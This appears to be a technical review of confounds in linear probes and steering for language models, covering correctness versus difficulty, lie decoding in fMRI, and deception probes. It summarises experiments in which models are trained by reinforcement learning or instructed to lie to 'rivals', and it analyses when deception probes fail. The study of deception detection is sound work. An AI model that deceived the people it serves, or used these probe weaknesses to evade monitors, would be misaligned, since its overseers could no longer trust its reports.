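The test needs enough right answers to hard questions (the example has 150) and wrong answers to easy ones (50). As with regression, the measure of difficulty should come from other attempts by the same model. Using only two levels of difficulty will leave some variation within each. Even if the probe did perfectly in every row, it might still be detecting self-judgement.

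## Cases where the concept and its rival disagree

High accuracy is weak evidence about what a probe detects when the target and a rival variable nearly always agree. Suppose they agree on 90% of the test items. A probe that detects only the rival is then 90% accurate, and may well be more accurate than a probe that detects the target with some noise. But it is wrong on all of the other 10%, the conflict cases, where the two variables predict opposite scores. Negated statements and the prompts with square brackets both provided conflict cases for testing truth probes.

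A control task that varies the rival but leaves out the target can serve the same purpose. A decoder that detects only the target should perform at chance on such a task.

### A lie decoder that also detected selfishness

People often lie for their own benefit, so a decoder trained on lies may be detecting self-interest. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned people playing two games that separate lying from selfishness. In both games, the participant saw two ways to divide money with another person. Option A might give the participant $10 and the other person $7, and option B the reverse. The other person couldn't see the amounts and had to choose based on a message from the participant.

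In the deception game, the participant could send either "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite claim, and one of the two was false. In the control game, the participant could send either "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same message about option B. Lee and colleagues treat these messages as neither true nor false. The payoffs were the same in both games. Participants recommended the option that favoured themselves 61.9% of the time in the control game, but 54.6% of the time when doing so required a lie.

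Every lie in the deception game was also a selfish choice, and every truthful message was a generous one. Cross-validation within that game therefore cannot show whether a decoder has learned to detect lying or selfishness. The control game can, because people could be selfish in it without lying.

Forty people took part, but seven made nearly the same choice every time in at least one game, which left 33 for the analysis. Lee and colleagues trained a whole-brain decoder on 32 people's scans from the deception game and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for all 33. They tested it both on each person's average scans and on single trials.

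| What the decoder had to separate | Average scans (accuracy) | Single trials (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and truthful messages | 78.8% | 0.566 |
| Selfish and generous choices in the control game | 69.7% | 0.554 |
| Lies and selfish choices without a lie | not reported | about chance |

The decoder was right about 26 of the 33 people at 78.8% accuracy and 23 at 69.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). The third test is more informative because it doesn't rely on failing to find a difference. Lee and colleagues compare it to giving a pregnancy test to a group that includes people with cancers that raise the hormone the test detects. A pregnancy test can be accurate in the general population and still fail in that group.

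### Dual-goal tuning

The decoder relied on selfishness, but there could still be a separate signal for lying. Lee and colleagues developed dual-goal tuning to look for one. This method trains a decoder to predict lies while keeping its accuracy on the control game at chance.

Let b be the decoder's list of weights, one per voxel. Let C be another list, which records how strongly each voxel's signal goes up or down with selfish choices in the control game. The decoder's scores in that game are related to selfishness to the extent that b · C differs from zero. The correction is

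b′ = b − λ × (b · C) / (C · C) × C

If λ is 1, then b′ · C = b · C − b · C = 0, so the corrected scores no longer covary with selfishness in the training data. They may still covary with it in new people, so Lee and colleagues tuned λ to bring the relationship to zero in people left out of training.

A made-up example with two voxels illustrates the correction. A selfish choice raises the signal by 1 in both voxels, and lying raises it by a further 1 in the second voxel only. Lies in the deception game are also selfish, so they raise the two signals by 1 and 2. A decoder with weights (1, 2) gives lies high scores, but also scores selfish choices in the control game 3 points above generous ones. C is proportional to (1, 1), so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each weight and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Selfish choices in the control game then score the same as generous ones, while lies still score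 0.5 above truthful messages.

In this example, discarding every voxel that responds to selfishness would have left none. In the real data, Lee and colleagues tried discarding voxels, labelling all control-game trials as truthful, and regressing choices in the control game out of those in the deception game. These methods reduced the confounding only by making the decoder worse at detecting lies.

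Dual-goal tuning cut the correlation between the decoder's scores and selfish choices on single trials from 0.084 to −0.007, while the AUROC for lies fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. The corrected decoder could also separate lies from selfish choices that involved no lie, with an AUROC of 0.533 (p = 0.018). This is evidence that a signal remains, but the signal is far too weak for a practical lie detector, since a random lie would outscore a random selfish choice without a lie only 53% of the time.

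Lee and colleagues then applied the method to one small sphere of voxels at a time. Activity in the left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, had predicted lies well but no longer did after the correction. Activity in the superior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate cortex still predicted them. Depending on how strict the criterion was, 18% to 88% of the voxels that predicted lies also predicted selfish choices in the control game.

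The correction removes only what the two games have in common. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game requires people to consider whether a message is true, and that lying may also take more self-control and working memory. The remaining signal could therefore come from effort. This is a serious possibility because brain signals in frontal regions also grow with reaction time.

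A correctness probe could use the same correction with difficulty as the rival. The control data would be easy and hard questions that the model answered correctly, so difficulty would vary but correctness would not. This would be similar to the variant of LEACE that equalizes averages within each class, but it would change the probe's weights rather than the hidden states.

### Right answers that the model rejects

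Holding difficulty constant does not rule out the model's own judgement as a rival to answer correctness. Lu looked for cases where that judgement and the correctness of the answer disagree, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of mathematics problems and a set of questions about which actor played a given character in a film.

1. Sample eight answers to each question, and keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.
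2. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random.
3. After each answer, ask the same model whether it believes the answer is correct, and record the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".
4. Keep the pair only if both probabilities are at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.
5. Use as conflict cases the right answers that the model rejects and the wrong answers that it endorses.

This produced between 249 and 2,146 conflict cases for each combination of model and subject. Conflicts were common in the selected data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rejected 1,853 of the 2,780 right answers about films. But the selection favours questions on which the model is inconsistent and then confident in its judgement, so these figures don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

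Lu took each hidden state from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct. Lu built a standard probe by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty could not have shaped this direction. Lu then applied the direction from one subject to the conflict cases in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected more often than not, with an AUROC for this reversed order of 0.567 to 0.874. A probe built from correctness labels therefore mostly tracked the model's self-judgement when the two disagreed.

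A short derivation shows how this can happen. Suppose correctness shifts the hidden state by +c for right answers and −c for wrong ones, and self-judgement shifts it by +s for endorsed answers and −s for rejected ones. Here c and s are vectors. A probe that contrasts right, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones has the direction 2c + 2s. The average hidden state for wrong, endorsed answers differs from that for right, rejected ones by 2s − 2c. Multiplying the two gives the difference in the probe's score:

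(2c + 2s) · (2s − 2c) = 4(|s|² − |c|²)

The probe therefore follows whichever variable shifts the hidden state more, even if its training labels record only the other one. Lu also tested this contrast, and the probe ranked the wrong, endorsed answers higher in 91% of 280 combinations of model, subject and layer.

Lu next separated the two directions. For the self-judgement direction, Lu took the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, once among right answers and once among wrong ones, and averaged the two results. For the correctness direction, Lu took the difference between right and wrong answers, once among endorsed answers and once among rejected ones, and averaged these too. The table gives each direction's AUROC for its own target on the conflict cases in the other subject, averaged over the middle and later layers.

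| Model | Self-judgement, mathematics to films | Correctness, mathematics to films | Self-judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Every time, the self-judgement direction transferred and the correctness direction scored below chance, so the correctness direction still tended to rank answers by self-judgement. Lu found the same pattern when applying both directions to two multiple-choice benchmarks, when adjusting for answer length and the probability the model assigned to each answer, and when comparing only answers to the same question.

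The below-chance scores suggest that the separation was incomplete, possibly because Lu's labels for self-judgement are coarse. If the model is surer of the right answers among those it endorses, the difference between right and wrong answers in that group still contains some self-judgement. The results therefore don't show that hidden states lack a separate signal for correctness. There is some evidence for one in Llama-3.1-8B, where the correctness direction worked when Lu trained and tested the directions on mathematics alone, and did slightly better than the self-judgement direction. In the other seven single-subject tests, the correctness direction scored below chance.

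### Truth or the prescribed answer

Cases where the concept and its rival disagree can help only if the data contain them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, called perfect aliasing, in which two labels agree on every training example. Lying and selfishness were perfectly aliased in the deception game.

In Jayabahu's own game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the true value and rivals the false one. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe on either label gives exactly the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so

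AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

whenever researchers train the probe on allies and test it on rivals. A truth score of 0.2 and a prescribed-answer score of 0.8 are then the same result.

A truth probe can fall below chance on a deceptive model even when the model still represents the truth. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rivals. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the true value. Researchers who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

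The second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, which would not be available to someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying. It may also have been detecting a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model had to compute the value by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the later layers encode a computed result. But that model lied to rivals only some of the time, and reinforcement learning failed to produce a model that lied reliably on this version.

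A probe trained on perfectly aliased variables may follow either one. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, yet probes trained on allies still detected the truth on rivals, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Small changes to the prompt can also affect which variable a probe follows. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of its instructions and trained a separate probe on the ally trials for each. These probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained only on a reference prompt scored at least 0.875 on all 14 variants. On the variant where the two kinds of probe differed most, the variant's own probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the reference probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on new ally trials.

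### Being an answer and being the right answer

The choice of comparison can itself create a rival. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 multiple-choice questions to calculate a direction for correct answers in two ways. Both start with the hidden state for a question with its correct answer. The first subtracts the hidden state for the question without an answer, and the second subtracts the average of the hidden states for the question with each wrong answer.

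The first difference contains everything that changes when any answer follows the question, which Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness", as opposed to "correct-answer-ness". Right and wrong answers share it, so the second difference cancels it. Both methods also cancel any information about the question that the hidden state encodes in the same way with and without an answer. This should include much of the information about the question's difficulty.

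They then used each direction to choose among the answers to new questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy at the layer that worked best on a separate validation set.

| Model | Most probable answer | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
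| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The first direction was more consistent across questions, with a signal-to-noise ratio between 27 and 60, compared with 8 to 15 for the second. A researcher who judged the directions by consistency would have chosen the worse one. The exception was one layer of the Llama model, where the two directions were almost identical and both worked well.

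Even the second direction may not represent correctness. The wrong options in a multiple-choice test can be less plausible or less typical of the topic than the correct one, and the direction may reflect that difference. The direction also transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the false answer is often the one people expect.

### Effort, instruction and style in deception probes

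Lies can differ from honest statements in how much effort they take. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, scanned 23 people as they sent messages to an opponent in a game. The participants chose freely whether to deceive, and sometimes deceived by telling the truth because they expected the opponent not to believe it. In those trials they intended to deceive without saying anything false, although the two usually go together.

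| Type of message | Average reaction time |
|---|---|
| Honest truth | 2.57 seconds |
| Lie | 2.82 seconds |
| Truth told to deceive | 3.09 seconds |

People responded more slowly when they meant to deceive than when they were honest, even if what they said was true. Response times did not differ significantly between deceiving with true statements and deceiving with false ones. Both kinds of deception also produced more activity than honesty in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in reasoning about what other people think. Zheltyakova and colleagues attribute the extra load to the intention to deceive rather than to the false statement. A decoder for lies could rely on this load.

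A language model might instead be less certain of its words when it lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether probes were detecting this uncertainty, measured as entropy, in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probe scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with entropy, and regressing out entropy changed the AUROC by no more than 0.004. This is good evidence that the probes' performance did not depend on uncertainty, at least not linearly. But entropy is only one proxy for difficulty, so other forms of difficulty could still have contributed.

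Style mattered much more. Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. The failure therefore came from narrow training data, and there was a signal the probes could use that did not depend on one style. That signal may not be deception, because varying the style does not separate deception from the other things that accompany it.

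One such companion is the instruction to be honest or deceptive, which many deception probes use as their label. Jayabahu gives a formula for how well that label matches actual lying. Suppose the prompts are equally common and the model has a reason to lie. If it lies at rate h when told to be honest and at rate d when told to deceive, the two labels agree on a share of cases equal to

½ × [(1 − h) + d]

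With h = 5% and d = 60%, the labels agree on 77.5% of cases. If the model always obeys, the labels agree on every case, and nothing in the training data separates a lie from an instruction to lie. The probe is therefore harder to interpret when the model follows instructions more reliably.

Jayabahu also ran a control in which the model's reply stated no value and so could not be a lie. Probes could still separate the two instructions, so a high score on that task does not show that a probe detects lies. A better test would use only prompts that ask for deception and compare the replies in which the model complied with those in which it told the truth. Jayabahu tried this on a small scale, but only two of the five test sets had enough replies of each kind, and the results were largely inconclusive, with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

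### Hard questions answered correctly and easy ones answered wrongly

For difficulty, the equivalent cases are right answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. A probe trained to predict correctness should score the right answers higher if it tracks correctness, and the wrong answers higher if it tracks how easy the question is.

This conflict has little effect on ordinary scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, it occurs in only 7,500 of the 240,000 pairs of right and wrong answers, or about 3%. The table shows the scores of four imaginary probes on those answers. Each probe adds points for a right answer, an easy question or both, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The within-question column assumes that the model answers each question more than once.

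| Points for a right answer | Points for an easy question | Pooled AUROC | AUROC on conflict cases | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The first three probes have similar pooled scores but very different scores on the conflict cases. The last two have the same score on the conflict cases, although one contains a strong signal for correctness and the other contains none. Researchers therefore need both the conflict test, which shows which variable dominates a probe, and the within-question score, which shows whether the probe detects anything about the attempt.

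To run the test, a researcher would train the probe on an ordinary mix of answers and score it only on the conflict cases, measuring difficulty from other attempts as before. The main problem is that wrong answers to easy questions are rare and often odd. If the answer key were wrong for 2% of the 500 easy questions in the example, up to 10 of the 50 "wrong" answers could be right. Others might be unfinished, or a program might have failed to parse them. Right answers to hard questions may include lucky guesses, especially in multiple-choice tests. The researcher would have to check the labels by hand and compare the probe with a classifier that uses the text of the answers.

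Hallucinations that occur even though the model knows the answer would be a useful source of wrong answers to easy questions. *HACK* (2025) classifies false answers by the model's certainty and by whether it has the relevant knowledge. It studies when false answers occur by making ordinary changes to the prompt, such as having the user call the question "tricky". But such prompts would have to appear equally often with right and wrong answers, or the probe could learn to detect the wording.

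No published study seems to compare these two groups of answers directly. Gulati and Wunder come close to part of the test by scoring their probes separately at each of five difficulty levels for three models. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, yet the probes' AUROC barely changed, and the probes beat the model's own stated judgement in all 15 combinations of model and level, by 0.021 to 0.188. This makes it unlikely that the probes work only on easy problems. But difficulty varies little within a level, so a probe that combined correctness with difficulty could also do well at every level and still fail on the conflict cases.

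Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, crossed correctness with the model's uncertainty instead of difficulty. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On about 7,000 multiple-choice questions, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's confident right answers with its uncertain right answers, and separately with its confident wrong answers. Compared with the confident right answers, 700 features were more active only in the uncertain right answers, 255 only in the confident wrong answers, and 102 in both groups.

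The features for uncertainty were much stronger, with some differing between the groups by more than six standard deviations, while no feature linked to wrong answers reached 0.8. Membership in the separate group for wrong answers also depended heavily on which questions were included. When Patel and colleagues used all the questions instead of only the most and least certain quarters, just 7.5% of those 255 features stayed in the group, and most of the others became linked to uncertainty as well. They note that their uncertainty features may also reflect question difficulty.

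Another approach uses questions that one model answers correctly and another gets wrong. Difficulty that affects both models equally cannot explain why only one failed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted each model's correctness from its own hidden states at the end of the question, and then from another model's hidden states for the same question. Over all questions, the model's own hidden states predicted its correctness little or no better than the other model's did. The models agreed in correctness on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so anything that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's.

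On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. Part of this advantage may arise because one model succeeded and the other failed on every question in this set, so any signal in the second model's hidden states about its own success would predict the opposite of the first model's result. The gap is still evidence that at least one model's hidden states contain something specific to that model, beyond difficulty that both share. In mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues found no consistent advantage, even where the models disagreed. This fits with Bulut, who did not find a substantial early signal about individual attempts at mathematics problems.

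## Probe weights, interventions and whether the model uses what is decoded

A truth probe may need large weights on features that encode difficulty in order to cancel difficulty out. Large weights on those features therefore don't show that the probe relies on difficulty, nor does a probe's direction show where the model represents the concept.

### Weights that cancel difficulty

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate the mistake with an example of two sensors. One records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the heartbeat recording from the mixed one, so it gives both sensors equally strong weights, although only one contains the brain signal.

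The same can happen in a probe. Suppose two features of a hidden state are

x₁ = T + D and x₂ = D

where T is truth and D is difficulty. The best linear probe for truth has the weights (+1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = T. It has a large weight on a feature that contains nothing but difficulty, yet its score contains no difficulty at all.

An irrelevant feature can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first of two channels differs on average between the conditions. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps remove noise from the first. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong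 tissue.

They also give a formula that turns weights into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each feature varies with the probe's score:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The formula divides each feature's covariance with the score by the variance of the score. If T and D are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. For the weights (1, −1), Σw is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly locates truth in the first feature only.

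Weights can safely be interpreted directly only when the features are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true in brain imaging, and it isn't true in language models either. Ying and colleagues found that hidden states with 8,192 numbers varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so many of the numbers must be strongly correlated.

An activation pattern does not remove confounding, however. Suppose T is answer correctness and correlates with difficulty at −0.6, about as strongly as in the example of 1,000 questions. The weights (1, −1) still isolate correctness perfectly, but the pattern becomes (0.4, −0.6). The entry with the larger magnitude is for the feature that contains only difficulty, because that feature varies with correctness in these data.

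### The angle between truth and difficulty

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two-feature example, the best probe for difficulty has the weights (0, 1). The truth probe ignores difficulty, but its cosine with the difficulty probe is −0.71, which looks like a strong overlap. A cruder truth probe with the weights (1, 0) has the score T + D, which is heavily contaminated by difficulty, yet its cosine with the difficulty probe is 0.

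Ying and colleagues use a different cosine, which takes the covariance of the test data into account:

uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw)

For probes with weights u and w, this is simply the correlation between their scores. It gives the right answer for both truth probes:

| Weights of the truth probe | Its score | Ordinary cosine with the difficulty probe | Covariance-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | T | −0.71 | 0 |
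| (1, 0) | T + D | 0 | 0.71 |

Ying and colleagues tested how well the covariance-weighted and ordinary cosines predicted the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of truth and tested on another. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In one of their simulations, the ordinary cosine explained only 1%.

The covariance-weighted cosine is the better measure, but it still depends on the data. If correctness and difficulty correlate at −0.6, the scores of perfect probes for each will also correlate at −0.6, even though neither probe is contaminated by the other variable. The measure is therefore most useful on test data in which the two variables are unrelated, such as matched true and false statements.

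The angle between probe directions is also a weak indicator of behaviour. Across four versions of Jayabahu's deception game, the rate at which the model deceived rivals ranged from 47% to 100%, but the cosine between two fitted probe directions at the last layer stayed between 0.53 and 0.59.

### From decoding to representation

Even if a probe detects truth and nothing else, the model may not use what the probe detects. Ritchie and colleagues made a similar objection to brain decoding. They reject the "decoder's dictum", the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what brain activity represents. For them, a representation is an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information.

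1. Successful decoding shows that activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If a group of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it, since other parts of the brain have to read it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals to stand in for it.
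5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something, the activity probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues object mainly to the fourth step. Most researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not, but Ritchie and colleagues consider linear ones "informationally greedy" too. For example, in one fMRI study, researchers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Failure to decode information doesn't show that it is absent, either. Researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI signals in certain regions of the monkey brain, although single-neuron recordings show that those regions represent it strongly.

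Linking a decoder to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't consider it enough. In a 2007 study, two visual regions contained information about the category of a shape, but the information was clearer when people answered correctly in only one of them. This suggests that the brain uses the information in that region. But a region can contain information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Difficulty is an obvious candidate for such information, since it predicts errors whether or not the region helps cause them.

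They prefer to test a psychological model of how people use the brain activity. In some experiments, people categorised objects faster when their brain activity was further from a classifier's boundary, as such a model predicts. This pattern would also help to rule out difficulty. If a decoder detected only difficulty, reaction times would rise steadily from one side of the boundary to the other instead of peaking near it.

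The best reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that they set too strict a standard for what counts as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. Many scientists call a state a representation if it carries information in a usable form, and they take linear decoding as evidence that it does. On that definition, the dictum is much more plausible, and whether the brain uses the information is a separate question.

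This reply is stronger for language models than for fMRI. A voxel averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, and no part of the brain reads voxels. A probe uses the same numbers that the model's next layer receives, and that layer starts by rescaling them and taking weighted sums. If a probe can read something from a hidden state with a weighted sum, later layers could in principle do so too.

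But the reply does not help with confounds. It shows only that the model could plausibly use whatever the probe detects, which may still be difficulty. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that researchers try to show about a neural response: that it is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it. A truth probe whose output varies with difficulty fails on invariance, and intervening on the response tests only whether it is functional.

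### Changing a hidden state

A researcher can change any number in a language model's hidden state, run the remaining layers and see what the model writes. The prompt and weights stay the same, so apart from random sampling, any difference in the output comes from the edit. Neuroscientists don't have this much control over a brain. An fMRI scanner can only record activity, and brain stimulation can disturb a region but can't set all of its neurons to a chosen pattern.

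The two most common edits are

steering: h′ = h + αv
ablation: h′ = h − (u · h)u

Steering adds a chosen direction v, scaled by α, to the hidden state. Ablation removes the hidden state's component along a unit vector u.

A probe's weights can be a poor choice of direction for an intervention, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose the model itself calculates truth as x₁ − x₂ and difficulty as x₂. The table shows what happens when a researcher tries to make a statement seem truer or easier.

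| Added to (x₁, x₂) | Source of the direction | Change in truth | Change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Weights of the truth probe | +2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | Activation pattern of the truth probe | +1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | Weights of the difficulty probe, reversed | +1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | Activation pattern of the difficulty probe, reversed | 0 | −1 |

Both probes decode their variables perfectly, yet steering along either probe's weights changes both truth and difficulty. Steering along either activation pattern changes only the corresponding variable, but only because truth and difficulty are uncorrelated in the data. If their correlation were −0.6, the truth pattern would be (0.4, −0.6), and adding it would raise truth by 1 and lower difficulty by 0.6. Steering therefore needs balanced data as much as probing does.

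### Steering along difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the weights of a probe they had trained to predict how hard problems are for students. They tested seven steering strengths (α), from −3 ("easier") to +3 ("harder"), on 500 competition mathematics problems. Steering towards "easier" improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at −3. It also led the model to write shorter answers and more Python code. Steering towards "harder" generally reduced accuracy on medium and hard problems, although +1 improved it on hard ones.

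These results show that the edit affects behaviour, but not that it does so by changing the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty. In the example Lugoloobi and Russell print, the unsteered model repeats one word until it reaches the length limit, while the steered model writes a short solution with some code and gets the right answer. A direction that stopped the repetition, or prompted the model to write code, could produce much of the improvement. As the table shows, steering with a difficulty probe's weights can also change other variables. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, and they acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model.

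Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, ran a better-controlled test and found no effect. They measured difficulty by the length of a model's reasoning and trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict the logarithm of that length. On held-out problems, the predictions had a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 with the actual lengths. In a preregistered experiment on 60 problems, they then steered Qwen3.5-4B at layer 15 by two standard deviations in each direction.

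| Edit | Change in the probe's reading at later layers | Change in log reasoning length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "harder" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to +0.111) |
| Towards "easier" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to +0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to +0.167) |

If reasoning length had followed the probe's reading, the model would have written about 30% to 45% more when steered towards "harder" than towards "easier". The observed difference was almost zero, with an interval from about 10% less to 12% more, which excludes the predicted increase at this steering strength. Accuracy didn't change either, so the edit hadn't damaged the model.

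The change in the probe's reading is weak evidence that the model uses the addition. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so much of what a researcher adds at layer 15 will still be there at layer 20. A probe can detect it there even if the model doesn't use it.

Ishraq and colleagues tested only one model, layer, direction and steering strength. Their probe also drew on about 20 to 50 directions, so the model might use difficulty in a way that steering along one of them does not affect. They note that Sheng and colleagues found a direction in 2025 that did change reasoning length. The two difficulty studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and measures of difficulty. Together they show that a direction can predict difficulty well even when steering along it has no predictable effect.

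### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to judge them incorrectly. Their probe, the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers.

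They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Next, they removed sets of 16 features and measured the effects on the model's answers and on the probe's score.

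| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Alignment depends only on the probe's weights and doesn't take into account how active a feature is, so using it is much like interpreting weights without the covariance of the data. The set chosen using activity as well changed the most answers and also had the largest effect on the probe. The features the probe relies on and those that drive behaviour therefore overlap considerably,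 but a researcher can't find the overlap from the weights alone.

The role of these features in the model is less clear. In a test with 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the edit, so it had far more of those answers to change. The edit changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller imbalance.

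The model also did not lie very reliably, since it called nearly nine in ten statements true. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33% after the edit, so removing the features did not make it more honest. The features might encode whether the statement is true, how familiar it is, or a bias towards the word "True". Any of these would give the direction a real effect on the answer, so we cannot tell from this experiment which one the features encode.

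Ying and colleagues found a direction that detected truth across every kind of statement they tested, but steering along it made the model's performance slightly worse. Steering instead along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A probe that passes the transfer tests may therefore detect something that the model encodes but hardly uses.

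Kirin tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction for answer correctness, including the probe's weights and the difference between the average hidden states for successful and failed answers. None consistently improved the model's success on new questions. One adapter trained by reinforcement learning increased the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

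Kirin's tests were small, and a failure of this kind is weak evidence that the model does not use the signal. A hidden state might contain a signal that an answer is going wrong, and the model might use it to sound less sure, but removing that signal would not give the model the right answer.

### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a more demanding test. They trained a language model to follow a simple system through a series of moves and write down the system's state after each one. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. If the model uses that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

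When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the result changed to match 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have this effect, so the model must have been computing with the new value.

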